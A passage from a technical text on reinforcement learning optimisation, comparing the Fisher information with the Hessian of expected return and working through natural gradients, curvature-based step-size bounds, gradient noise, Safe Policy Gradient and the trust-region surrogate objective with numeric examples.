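log π_{θ+Δ} ≈ log π_θ + Δᵀ∇log π_θ + ½Δᵀ∇²log π_θ Δ

Subtracting this from log π_θ and averaging leaves two terms. The average of ∇log π_θ is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the term in Δ disappears. The same fact makes the average of −∇²log π_θ equal to the average of ∇log π_θ ∇log π_θᵀ. Averaging over states then gives

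KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

Lecture slides from Harvard derive the same result by differentiating the KL divergence twice at the current policy (Δ = 0), which shows that F is its Hessian there. The expansion has no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at that point.

In the one-decision task, the square of ∇log π is (1−p)² for the right action and p² for the wrong one. Averaging the squares over the policy's actions gives F = p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a change of 0.405 in θ. The approximation gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.405² = 0.0205, and the true value is 0.0204. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a change of 2.2, and the approximation gives 0.60 when the true value is 0.51. Like the Taylor expansion of J, the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

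### Cases where F and H differ

If the right action in the one-decision task earns a reward of R instead of 1, the expected return becomes Rp and H is multiplied by R.

| p | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.072R |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.072R |

At p = 0.5, F is at its maximum and H is zero. The action probabilities are most sensitive to θ there, but they change at a nearly constant rate, so the return is almost linear in θ. At p = 0.9, F is 0.09 for every R. With R = 100, H is −7.2, and raising θ by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 between the old and new policies. The return rises by 3.7, compared with 4.5 under a linear approximation.

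Multiplying the reward by 100 also multiplies the slope by 100, so the shortfall remains the same fraction of the predicted gain. The two one-step tasks with normally distributed actions distinguish F from H without this complication, because both tasks have a slope of 6 at θ = 0. For a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, F is 1/σ².

| Reward | σ | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(a − 3)² | 1 | 1 | −2 |
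| −(a − 3)² | 0.1 | 100 | −2 |
| −6(a − 0.5)² | 1 | 1 | −12 |
| −6(a − 0.5)² | 0.1 | 100 | −12 |

Changing the reward changes the Hessian H sixfold but does not affect the Fisher information F. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 increases F a hundredfold without changing H, because the spread of actions lowers the expected return by an amount that does not depend on θ. If θ moves by 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.125 when σ = 1 and 12.5 when σ = 0.1, but the gain in expected return is the same in both cases.

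Long tasks can make the return very sensitive to small changes in behaviour. When the agent needs ten right decisions in a row and p = 0.5, H is 22.5 times J, while F is still 0.25. Changing p from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4 gives an average divergence of 0.02 per decision, the same as in the one-decision task. But the increase to 0.6 multiplies the expected return by about six, and the decrease to 0.4 removes almost 90% of it.

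The opposite case is a choice between two actions that earn the same reward. J is then constant, so g and H are zero for every θ, but F is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely. Noise in the estimated gradient can push the policy almost entirely towards one action without changing the return. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) warn about updates that barely change the objective but shift the policy a great deal, because the new policy collects different data, which can destabilise later training. They therefore estimate both ½ΔᵀHΔ and ½ΔᵀFΔ for each proposed update to a language model.

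### The natural gradient

The gradient g is the direction of steepest ascent only if distance means ordinary distance between parameter vectors. Kakade's alternative is to measure distance by the change in the action distributions. The learner then looks for the Δ that maximises gᵀΔ while ½ΔᵀFΔ stays at some small fixed value. At the maximum, g must be a multiple of FΔ, so the best direction is

F⁻¹g

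This is the natural gradient, and using it in place of g gives the natural policy gradient method. Trust-region methods add a rule for the step length.

Kakade objects to the plain gradient because its units are inconsistent. If a parameter θ is a length in metres, its update should also be in metres, but the slope of J with respect to θ is in return per metre. Training φ instead, where θ = 10φ, makes the slope ten times as large, so each step in φ is ten times as long. Each unit of φ also moves θ by 10, so the policy changes 100 times as much for the same step size. The natural gradient divides the slope by F, which also becomes 100 times as large, so the policy changes by the same amount as before.

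In the one-decision task, g = p(1−p)R and F = p(1−p), so the natural gradient is R for every policy. The plain gradient at p = 0.01 is only 0.0099R, so an agent that starts there and follows the plain gradient improves very slowly.

Kakade shows a more severe slowdown in a task with two states, i and j. Staying in i gives a reward of 1 per step, and staying in j gives 2. The agent is initially in i 80% of the time. The plain gradient weights each state's parameters by how often the agent visits that state, so the agent learns to stay in i faster than it learns to stay in j. It then visits j even less and learns more slowly there. The share of time spent in j fell to about one step in ten million before the agent found the best policy. The natural gradient, F⁻¹g, removes this weighting when each state has its own parameters, because the state weight appears in both g and F and cancels. It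 reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. Kakade computed the derivatives exactly, so the comparison leaves out sampling noise, which would make the plain gradient's problem worse.

In another of Kakade's simulations, the agent had to keep a noisy one-dimensional system near zero. The natural gradient reached a given cost in about a thousandth of the time the plain gradient needed. Its learning curves still changed somewhat when Kakade rescaled the parameters. Kakade attributed this to the state weights in F, but these depend only on the policy, so rescaling does not affect them. A likelier cause is the small term, about 0.001 times the identity matrix, that Kakade added to F in all the simulations to keep it invertible. This term stays the same when the parameters are rescaled.

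The natural gradient does not use the curvature of return. The two normal-distribution tasks have the same g and F, and therefore the same natural gradient. When σ = 1, this equals the plain gradient, so a step size of 0.25 again raises the return in one task and lowers it in the other.

Kakade also proves that, for softmax policies with linear scores, a very long natural-gradient step makes the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value in every state. A long plain-gradient step guarantees only actions that are better than average. This difference helps explain why the natural gradient is fast far from an optimum. Even so, the long step may not improve the policy, because the values describe the old policy. Kakade notes that switching to the highest-valued actions does not in general improve the policy when the values are approximate.

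### When F stands in for part of H

The practice of treating F as curvature comes from statistics. When a model learns to predict labels by maximising their average log-probability, the Hessian of this objective approaches −F as the model's predictions approach the true distribution of the labels. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ then gives an approximate Newton step.

The objective in reinforcement learning is expected return, so the same argument doesn't apply, but the vocabulary has carried over. *Finite-Time Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Neural Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2022) describes the natural policy gradient as a quasi-Newton method, a term for methods that approximate the Hessian. Liu and colleagues classify trust region policy optimization, which relies on the same KL divergence, as a first-order method. Their label fits better because neither g nor F contains second derivatives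 of the return.

The policy Hessian theorem shows how F relates to H. Without their Q(s,a) weights, H₁ would be a positive multiple of F and H₂ would be the same multiple of −F, so their sum is nonzero only because of those weights. If every action in every state had the same Q, H₁ and H₂ would cancel, and the cross terms would also vanish because all policies would earn the same return. H would then be zero even though F would not be. Kakade suspected some relation between F and H₁ + H₂, the part of H that contains ∇²π, but noted that F lacks the Q weights.

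F is a better substitute for −H₂ alone than for the full −H. Furmston and Lever compare the natural gradient with the H₂ method by treating each matrix as a measure of distance. The natural gradient restricts movement in directions that change behaviour in frequently visited states. The H₂ method also takes value into account, restricting movement most where frequently visited states and actions have high value and allowing longer steps where they have low value. Suppose a robot visits two rooms equally often, and Q is near 100 in one and near 1 in the other. If two similar parameters each affect only one room, they have equal weight in F, but the parameter for the first room has about 100 times as much weight in −H₂.

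Adding a large constant to every reward nearly removes this difference. In a task that never ends, adding c to each reward adds c/(1−γ) to every Q. When c is large, this added term is much larger than the variation in Q, so −H₂ becomes nearly proportional to F and the H₂ method moves in almost the same direction as the natural gradient.

Near an optimum, the natural gradient lacks the quadratic convergence of Newton's method because F and H differ. Like the plain gradient, it generally reduces the remaining error by a roughly constant factor at each step. *Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Kordabad, Esfahani and colleagues, 2022) explains why for deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state. For these policies, F is the average of ∇π ∇πᵀ, where π is now the chosen action. F matches the paper's approximate Hessian if Q has curvature 1 in every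 direction of the action space, which nothing in an ordinary task ensures, and the term with the second derivatives of π is zero.

The worked example has one parameter. The state is a number s, the next state is s + a plus noise, the policy is a = −θs, and the agent minimises a discounted sum of ½(s² + a²). With γ = 0.9, the best θ is about 0.59, and the second derivative of the total cost there is about 2.4 times F. A natural-gradient step with α = 1 therefore overshoots the optimum and lands about 1.4 times as far from it as it started. The updates converge for any α below about 0.82. A smaller step size corrects the mismatch in this example, but with many parameters the ratio of curvature to F differs between directions, so no single step size is right for all of them.

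Kordabad and colleagues replace F with the part of the Hessian that needs no model of the transitions. This part converges to the full Hessian at the optimum if the policy class contains the best policy. Far from the optimum it can have eigenvalues of the wrong sign, and they suggest adding a multiple of F to correct this. F is better suited to limiting the step length in this way than to approximating curvature.

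F does match the curvature of the objective in one important case. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of the action distribution, to keep the agent exploring. In the one-decision task, this bonus changes the slope from F·R to F·(R − τθ), so the best parameter is θ = R/τ. The second derivative of the new objective at that point is exactly −τF. A natural-gradient step of size 1/τ reaches the optimum from any starting point.

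Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Approximate Newton policy gradient algorithms*, for finite tasks with a separate probability for each action in each state. They split the second derivatives of the regularised objective into a diagonal matrix, which comes from the entropy bonus, and a remainder that vanishes at the optimum. Using only the diagonal matrix reproduces the natural policy gradient, which explains why the natural policy gradient converges quickly in this setting. In their experiments, the method typically converged in fewer than ten iterations, even on problems with hundreds of thousands of states. Li and colleagues call the match more or less a coincidence, because neither the natural gradient nor the entropy bonus was designed with second derivatives of the return in mind. The curvature that F captures here comes from the bonus, so it disappears as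 τ goes to zero.

### The same policy in different parameters

H also differs from F in how it responds to a change of parameters. Suppose an engineer describes the same policies with new parameters φ, and let B be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. Then

- g becomes Bᵀg
- F becomes BᵀFB
- H becomes BᵀHB + Σ_k g_k ∇²θ_k

The last term, where ∇²θ_k is the matrix of second derivatives of θ_k with respect to φ, has no counterpart for F. It is zero if θ is a linear function of φ. Otherwise, it adds curvature that comes from the choice of parameters and the slope of J.

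The one-decision task at p = 0.9 shows how much this matters. The parameter can be the log-odds θ, as before, the probability p, or the square root of p.

| Parameter | Slope of J | H | F | ½ΔᵀFΔ for a move from p = 0.9 to 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.09R | −0.072R | 0.09 | 0.0006 |
| p | R | 0 | 11.1 | 0.0006 |
| √p | 1.9R | 2R | 40 | 0.0006 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows, but the return curves downward in the first, is straight in the second and curves upward in the third. Unlike the entries of H, those of F vary in a way that compensates for the different lengths of the parameter change, so F gives nearly the same KL divergence for the same small change in behaviour.

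At a stationary point, g is zero, so the extra term vanishes. A small change in the policy then has the same second-order effect on return under any smooth, invertible choice of parameters. Whether the point is a maximum, a minimum or a saddle therefore doesn't depend on the choice of parameters, provided that H has no zero eigenvalues. The sizes of the eigenvalues still depend on that choice, because H becomes BᵀHB. For example, measuring a parameter in units ten times as large multiplies its curvature by 100.

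Neural networks allow such rescaling. In a network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying the weights and bias entering a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 does not change the policy. But the second derivative of J becomes 100 times as large with respect to each outgoing weight and one hundredth as large with respect to each incoming weight. The term "high-curvature policy" therefore describes a policy under a particular parametrisation, and comparing the largest eigenvalue of H between two differently built networks is a poor guide to which policy is more fragile.

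Methods differ in how much their updates depend on the choice of parameters. Furmston and Lever trained a two-parameter policy on Kakade's two-state task in the original parameters and again after a linear transformation. The plain gradient took a different path through the space of policies each time, while their full Gauss-Newton methods followed the same path both times. Newton's method is also unaffected by linear changes of parameters, but not by nonlinear ones, which add a term to the Hessian H. The direction of the natural gradient corresponds to the same change in behaviour under any smooth invertible change of parameters, although steps of finite length can still end at slightly different policies.

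### The Hessian of the training loss

Most software for training neural networks minimises a loss computed from a batch of data. To train a policy, programmers write a loss whose gradient is an estimate of −g. A common choice is the negative of log π_θ(a|s) times the observed return or estimated advantage, averaged over the batch. The software can differentiate this loss a second time, but the result is not an estimate of −H.

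The reason is that the batch stays fixed while the software differentiates. J is an average over the runs that the policy produces, so changing θ also changes which runs occur. The estimator that Liu and colleagues use makes the difference visible. For one run, it is

∇ĝ + ĝ(∇log P)ᵀ

where ĝ is the run's gradient estimate and P is the run's probability. Differentiating the loss twice gives only the first term, with its sign reversed. The second term accounts for the change in sampling.

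An alternative loss replaces the log-probability with the ratio π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s). The two losses have the same gradient at the old policy but different second derivatives. The table compares the average second derivative of each negated loss with H in the one-decision task.

| Quantity | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability × return | −0.125R | −0.081R |
| Log-probability × advantage | 0 | 0 |
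| Ratio × advantage | 0 | −0.072R |
| H | 0 | −0.072R |

In the notation of the policy Hessian theorem, the first three rows are H₂, A₂ and A₁ + A₂. The ratio gives the correct answer here only because the task has a single decision. With two decisions, it gives 0 at p = 0.5, while H is 0.125R, because the loss leaves out the cross terms. Melo and colleagues also model the Hessian for a language model's last layer as A₁ + A₂ without the cross terms, so their formula leaves out the interaction between the choice of one word and the policy's later choices.

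Other terms in the loss can add curvature that doesn't come from the return. Many agents train a second network to predict the return, and the second derivatives of its squared error are those of the prediction error, not of the return. Furmston and Lever note that the Gauss-Newton approximation for squared errors converges to the true Hessian as those errors go to zero, but this result applies to the predictor's loss and doesn't carry over to J. Some algorithms also add β times the KL divergence from the old policy to the loss, which adds βF to its second derivatives at that policy. In the one-decision task at p = 0.5, a ratio loss with β = 4 has a second derivative of 1, although H is zero.

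## Why high curvature calls for small steps

An update that follows the gradient can lower the expected return if J curves downward sharply enough along the way. The argument for taking small steps where curvature is high has four premises:

1. The second-order expansion of J is accurate over the length of the update.
2. The directional curvature along the update is strongly negative.
3. The learner sets the length of the update from the gradient, without measuring curvature.
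4. A fall in return does harm.

If all four premises hold, a long update carries the policy past the point where J stops rising, and the gradient alone can't be used to predict this. A shorter update in the same direction avoids the decrease in J. Melo and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models, where ordinary gradient ascent also ignores the Hessian term. But each premise can fail, and some failures favour longer steps.

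### The guaranteed gain

The curvature at θ cannot guarantee anything by itself, because it may change before the update ends. A guarantee needs a bound that holds over the whole path. The smoothness constant L is an upper bound on the absolute eigenvalues of H over a region of parameters. Within that region, the slope along any straight line falls by at most L per unit of distance, so

J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + gᵀΔ − ½L‖Δ‖²

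For a gradient step, Δ = αg, and the gain in return is at least

α‖g‖² − ½Lα²‖g‖²

The first term is the gain that the slope predicts, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. This lower bound is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2L), and falls to zero at α = 2/L. A longer step may still raise the return, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

In the two one-step tasks with a slope of 6, L is 2 and 12, so the limits on α are 1 and about 0.17. A step size of 0.25 is between these limits, which is why it raised the return in the task with L = 2 and lowered it in the task with L = 12.

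Making the step size α too large does more harm than making it too small. When the curvature is −L all along the path, a step half as long as the best one still achieves three quarters of the best gain. A step three times as long as the best one lowers the return by three times the best gain, and a step five times as long lowers it by fifteen times the best gain. When L is uncertain, overestimating it is therefore safer than underestimating it, because a higher estimate gives a smaller step.

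### A policy near a cliff

Suppose the agent draws a number a from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1. The reward is a if a is at most 1, and −10 if a is larger. The agent should make θ large but keep it far enough below 1 that a rarely exceeds 1. The expected return J is smooth in θ because the action is random. If the policy always chose a = θ, its return would jump at θ = 1 and have no second derivative there.

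At θ = 0.7, the edge is three standard deviations away, and the action exceeds 1 about once in 740 runs. J is about 0.685, its slope is 0.51 and its second derivative is −14.7. The table shows the results of gradient steps of different sizes.

| Step size α | New θ | Change that the slope predicts | Change predicted with curvature | Actual change in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/35 | 0.715 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
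| 1/14.7 | 0.735 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 2/14.7 | 0.770 | 0.036 | 0 | −0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.13 | −0.35 | −3.4 |

With α = 0.5, the policy goes over the edge on about a third of its runs, and J drops to about −2.7. The slope alone predicts a gain of 0.13. Adding the second derivative changes the prediction to a loss of 0.35. A learner using this quadratic model would correctly reject the step, but the actual fall is almost ten times as large as the model predicts.

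This happens because the curvature grows in size along the path, from −14.7 at θ = 0.7 to about −269 at θ = 0.9. It also makes the gain in the third row negative, where the quadratic model predicts no gain. Bounding the curvature over the path avoids this error. The second derivative never exceeds 35 in size between θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.735, so L = 35 is valid there. The step in the first row, with α = 1/35, has a guaranteed gain of 0.0037 and an actual gain of 0.0057. The highest J is only about 0.692, at θ = 0.725, so this cautious step captures most of the available improvement.

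Low curvature at the current parameters is not evidence that a long step is safe. Further from the edge, at θ = 0.5, the second derivative is about −0.008, and J is almost exactly a straight line with slope 1. Both predictions are that a step with α = 0.5 will raise J by 0.5. Instead, θ lands at 1, half of the actions go over the edge, and J falls from 0.5 to about −4.5. In this case, the premise that the expansion is accurate fails.

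The next update does not necessarily repair the damage. At θ = 0.956 the slope is about −39, so another step with α = 0.5 sends θ to about −18.6, where J is also about −18.6. The slope there is 1 again, and the learner needs almost 40 more updates to climb back. It can then overshoot again because its step size has not changed.

A limit on the change in behaviour would also have ruled out the original step, which has a KL divergence of 3.3.

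### Noise in the gradient

So far the learner has known g exactly. In practice it has an estimate ĝ, equal to g plus random noise with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each entry of the estimate. The step is now αĝ. On average, its first-order effect is still α‖g‖², because the noise averages to zero. Its second-order effect contains ĝᵀHĝ, in which the squares of the noise do not average to zero. The expected change in return is about

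α‖g‖² + ½α²(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ))

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the term in brackets is negative, the best α is ‖g‖² divided by its size, and the expected change is zero at twice that α.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive this formula for a training loss, with the signs reversed because a loss should fall. Averaging over N independent samples divides the noise covariance by N, which leads to a simple rule:

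best α = (best α for the exact gradient) / (1 + B/N)

The noise scale B is tr(HΣ) for a single sample divided by gᵀHg. With B samples per update, the best step is half as long as it would be without noise. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) starts from the same expansion.

In the cliff example at θ = 0.7, the slope is 0.51, but an estimate of it from a single run has a standard deviation of about 14, so B is about 750. A learner that collects 75 runs per update should therefore use a step about one eleventh as long as the exact gradient would allow.

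McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks, including Atari games and the game Dota 2. They acknowledge that the derivation makes many unfounded assumptions. The result is weaker evidence about H than it appears, because an agent's loss can be a surrogate for return rather than J itself, and because in most of the experiments they measured a simpler ratio, the total variance divided by ‖g‖², which leaves out the Hessian.

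Rare disasters also make the slope and curvature hard to estimate, which the formula doesn't show. At θ = 0.7, about 87% of batches of 100 runs contain no action beyond the edge. In those batches, the average estimate of the slope is 0.96 rather than the true 0.51, and the average estimate of the second derivative is about −1.4 rather than −14.7. The learner could have rejected the step with α = 0.5 by measuring the curvature, but only if it had enough runs that some had already gone over the edge.

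### Bounding the curvature in advance

To use α = 1/L, the learner needs a value for L without exploring the whole landscape. Papini and colleagues derive one from the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the type of policy. They require three averages to stay below fixed limits in every state and for every θ:

- ψ limits the average length of ∇log π_θ(a|s)
- κ limits the average squared length of ∇log π_θ(a|s)
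- ξ limits the average size of ∇²log π_θ(a|s), measured by its largest absolute eigenvalue

If no reward exceeds R in size, then

L = R/(1−γ)² · (2γψ²/(1−γ) + κ + ξ)

Each part of the bound limits one part of the Hessian in the policy Hessian theorem. Q is at most R/(1−γ) in size and the state weights ρ_θ(s) sum to 1/(1−γ), which limits H₁ to κR/(1−γ)² and H₂ to ξR/(1−γ)². The gradient of Q can be as large as γψR/(1−γ)², so each of the two cross terms can reach γψ²R/(1−γ)³.

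For an agent that draws a single number from a normal distribution, with a mean linear in θ and a fixed standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

L = 2φ²R/(σ²(1−γ)²) · (1 + 2γ/(π(1−γ)))

where φ is the greatest length of the feature vector and π is the number 3.14. A softmax policy with linear scores has a similar constant, in which a temperature takes the place of σ.

The bound L grows quickly with the length of the task. With φ, R and σ all equal to 1, L is 2 when γ = 0 and about 1.3 million when γ = 0.99. The cross terms account for 98% of the larger value. Gradients can also be large in long tasks, which partly compensates for the small α, but even the largest gradient allowed by the same assumptions would move the parameters by only about 0.006 per update.

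L also grows as 1/σ², because a nearly deterministic policy barely smooths abrupt changes in reward. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the cliff example cuts the largest second derivative from about 269 to about 30. However, the agent must then aim further from the edge, and the best achievable J falls from 0.69 to 0.19. *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration* (Papini, Battistello and Restelli, 2020) addresses this trade-off by adjusting σ using a separate objective that accounts for both learning speed and the quality of the final policy.

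Programmers more often train σ by gradient ascent along with the other parameters. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) points out that this breaks convergence guarantees that assume a fixed σ. If σ can shrink towards zero, no finite L bounds the curvature throughout training.

Bounds of this kind remain standard. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives smoothness from bounds on ∇log π and ∇²log π in tasks where the future can depend on the whole history. These bounds must hold for every action rather than on average. A normal distribution over all real numbers doesn't meet this requirement, because ∇log π grows without limit as the action moves away from the mean. Papini and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding averages instead.

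### The safe policy gradient algorithm

In *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (2013), Pirotta and Restelli chose the step size for policies with normally distributed actions by maximising a quadratic lower bound on the gain in expected return. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) also chose the number of runs. Papini and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to other policies, including softmax, and called the resulting algorithm Safe Policy Gradient.

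The algorithm needs a limit on the error of the estimated gradient. Papini and colleagues assume a number ε such that, with N runs, the error ‖ĝ − g‖ is at most ε/√N with probability at least 1 − δ. The user picks δ, for example 0.05, and a bound on the variance of the estimate supplies ε. Each update then has three stages:

1. The agent collects runs until N is at least 4ε²/‖ĝ‖².
2. The algorithm sets α = 1/(2L).
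3. It changes the parameters by αĝ.

With the required number of runs, the error in ĝ is at most half the length of ĝ. The slope of J along ĝ is then at least half the estimated slope, so the first-order gain is at least ½α‖ĝ‖². Curvature can reduce this gain by at most ½Lα²‖ĝ‖², so with α = 1/(2L) the total gain is at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). More runs would allow a longer step, but this step size and number of runs give the largest guaranteed gain per run. As the policy approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks, so the algorithm collects more runs.

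The probability 1 − δ applies to each update separately. One simple way to be 95% sure that none of 1,000 updates lowers the return is to divide 0.05 by 1,000, which gives δ = 0.00005. Since ε² is proportional to 1/δ in this method, every update then needs 1,000 times as many runs to keep ε the same.

The cliff example shows how conservative the constants are. For actions above −10, no reward exceeds 10 in size, so R = 10 and the formula gives L = 2,000. The algorithm's step size is 1/4,000, which moves θ from 0.7 to about 0.7001. With δ = 0.05, the update needs about 3 million runs. The 2019 paper has no experiments, and Papini and colleagues concede that the number of runs is a concern. They suggest estimating L from data instead, which gives up the formal guarantee, but they expect the behaviour to stay safe because the rest of the method assumes the worst case.

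### Positive curvature and curvature across the step

The definition of L treats upward and downward curvature alike, but only downward curvature makes a step worse than predicted, so the guarantee needs only a limit on how negative the eigenvalues of H can be. In the two-decision task, for example, the second derivative ranges from about −0.12 to 0.15, so the limit can be 0.12 instead of 0.15. The difference is small there, but it could be large in a task where most of the curvature is upward.

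However, positive curvature does not justify an arbitrarily long step. J cannot exceed R/(1−γ), so it cannot curve upward indefinitely along a rising path. Taking longer steps where H is positive assumes that the curvature stays positive until the step ends.

To second order, curvature perpendicular to the update doesn't affect how much one step along the exact gradient changes J, because H enters the expansion only through dᵀHd. For example, if g = (1, 0) and H is diagonal with entries 0 and −100, a step with α = 0.6 raises J by 0.6, the same as the first-order estimate.

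Noise in the gradient estimate changes the result. If the estimate's second entry has a standard deviation of 0.2, then tr(HΣ) = −100 × 0.04 = −4 and the expected change is 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, so the update now lowers the return on average. A thousand perpendicular directions, each with a curvature of −1 and a variance of 0.004, would have the same effect. Policies with millions of parameters have many such directions, and the noise moves the parameters along all of them.

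Repeated steps can diverge even when the gradient has no noise. On a quadratic surface, each update with step size α multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + αλ. For λ = −100 and α = 0.6, the factor is −59, so a component of 0.001 becomes −0.059 after one update and about 3.5 after two. The curvature along this eigenvector stays irrelevant only if the exact gradient has no component along it.

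### Local bounds and longer steps

A more serious objection is that a single L for all parameters describes the worst place in the landscape, where the learner may never go. In the cliff example, L = 2,000 is about 136 times the curvature at θ = 0.7. Part of this gap exists because the bound is loose, as the second derivative never exceeds 269 in size. Some of the looseness depends on the arbitrary level of reward. Adding 4.5 to every reward would cut R from 10 to 5.5 and L from 2,000 to 1,100 without changing H. The remaining factor of about 18 reflects the difference in curvature between θ = 0.7 and the most sharply curved part of the cliff.

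*Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (2021) replaces the step size 1/L, where L bounds the curvature everywhere, with 1/L(θ), where L(θ) bounds it only near θ. The learner must be able to calculate L(θ) to use this step size.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, derive a local limit on curvature for language models that answer questions with a single correct answer. If p is the probability of answering a question correctly, the variance of the reward is V = p(1−p). For softmax policies with linear scores, they prove that the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue for that question is at most 4X²V, where X limits the size of the features. As the cliff example showed, a limit at one point is not enough for a finite step, so they also prove that the curvature stays below 2.5X²√V within a distance of √V/X from the current parameters.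 With X = 1 and p = 0.99, this local limit is about 0.25, compared with a global limit of 1, so the learner can safely use a step size about four times as large. The gradient's length is at most 2XV, so a step with α = 1/(2.5X²√V) covers at most 0.8√V/X and stays inside the region where the limit holds.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, already divides each question's update by √V, the standard deviation of that question's reward. Ge and colleagues argue that this division adapts the step size to local curvature. Their proof that it speeds up learning assumes exact gradients and, for GRPO itself, that the features of different questions do not overlap. In their experiments, the division improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the difference was not statistically significant for one with 7 billion.

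For softmax policies that make one decision, the curvature shrinks with the gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) cites a proof that no eigenvalue of the Hessian H exceeds 3‖g‖ in absolute value, where g is the gradient. The learner can therefore divide the gradient by its length and move a fixed distance at each update, even where the expected return is almost flat. With exact gradients, this method approaches the best policy exponentially fast.

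Such bounds do not hold for every policy. At the best θ in the cliff example, the slope is zero but the second derivative is about −27.5, so no multiple of ‖g‖ can bound its magnitude. Sampling can also remove the advantage of the longer steps. According to *Small steps no more* (2025), normalised gradients can lock the learner into an inferior action, as the natural gradient did in the two-armed example.

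### The cost of excessive caution

*Small steps no more* also contains the strongest theoretical case against small steps. It proves that the ordinary policy gradient finds the best action with any constant step size, however large, if a softmax policy makes a single decision and no two actions have the same average reward. The gradient contains a factor that shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, so the agent commits to any one action slowly enough that it never stops trying alternatives.

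The accompanying experiment used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. An earlier theorem required a step size below about 0.00007 for such a task. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly approached the best action. But one of ten runs with a step size of 100 and three of ten with a step size of 1,000 were still far from it after a million steps. Expected return also rose and fell during training. The newer theorem therefore removes the need for small steps if only the eventual policy matters. It does not help when a fall in return during training does harm, and it has not been extended to tasks with several decisions.

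Small steps avoid harmful updates in those tasks, but they also slow learning, as Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) acknowledge. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which engineers commonly train with learning rates of 0.000003 or less and thousands of generated answers per update. These settings keep training stable but require more answers and more computation.

In the cliff example, starting at θ = 0 with exact gradients, a learner with α = 1/2,000 takes about 1,200 updates to reach θ = 0.6, while one with α = 0.1 takes six. The faster learner then overshoots the optimum repeatedly, and J moves between about 0.64 and 0.69. This violates monotonic improvement, but the learner never goes far over the edge and earns much more in total than the slow one over the first thousand updates. With α = 0.5, as before, the learner reaches the edge at its second update.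 The useful step sizes are far above 1/L, but without knowing where the edge is, there is no way to determine in advance that 0.1 is useful and 0.5 is too large.

Small steps do the most damage when the starting policy is harmful, because the agent keeps nearly the same policy for longer. The runs needed to estimate the gradient add to the harm. At θ = 0.7, the 3 million runs that Safe Policy Gradient requires for a single update would include about 4,100 actions beyond the edge. The update would move θ slightly towards 0.725, where the return is highest but the agent goes over the edge more than twice as often as at 0.7.

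## Trust regions limit the change in behaviour

Steps based on the smoothness constant L are overcautious because they limit how far the parameters move according to the worst curvature anywhere. A trust-region method instead limits how much the agent's behaviour changes, usually by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The argument for this limit starts from an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies.

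### The performance difference lemma

Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one. The performance difference lemma states that

J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s,a)

The advantages come from the old policy, but the states and actions come from the new one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

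The proof uses the fact that the advantage A_π(s,a) is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state and V is the old policy's value function. Adding these terms along a run of the new policy, with discounting, cancels every V except the first. This leaves the run's return minus V(s₀), which averages to J(π′) − J(π).

It follows that the return cannot fall if the new policy's average advantage over the old one is zero or more in every state, however different the two policies are. With estimated advantages and a limited set of policies, this average will almost always be negative in some states. The return then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and the learner has data only from the old policy.

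### The surrogate objective

The surrogate objective avoids this problem by using the old policy's state weights:

J̃(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s,a)

The learner can estimate J̃ for any nearby policy from old runs by multiplying each action's advantage by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s).

At the old policy, the surrogate J̃ equals the return J because the advantages in each state average to zero. Both also have gradient g there, because the policy gradient theorem, like the gradient of J̃, contains no derivative of the state weights. Differentiating J̃ twice gives A₁ + A₂ in the notation of the policy Hessian theorem, so the surrogate's curvature omits only H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ.

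Subtracting the two formulas shows where the missing curvature comes from:

J(π′) − J̃(π′) = Σ_s (ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s,a)

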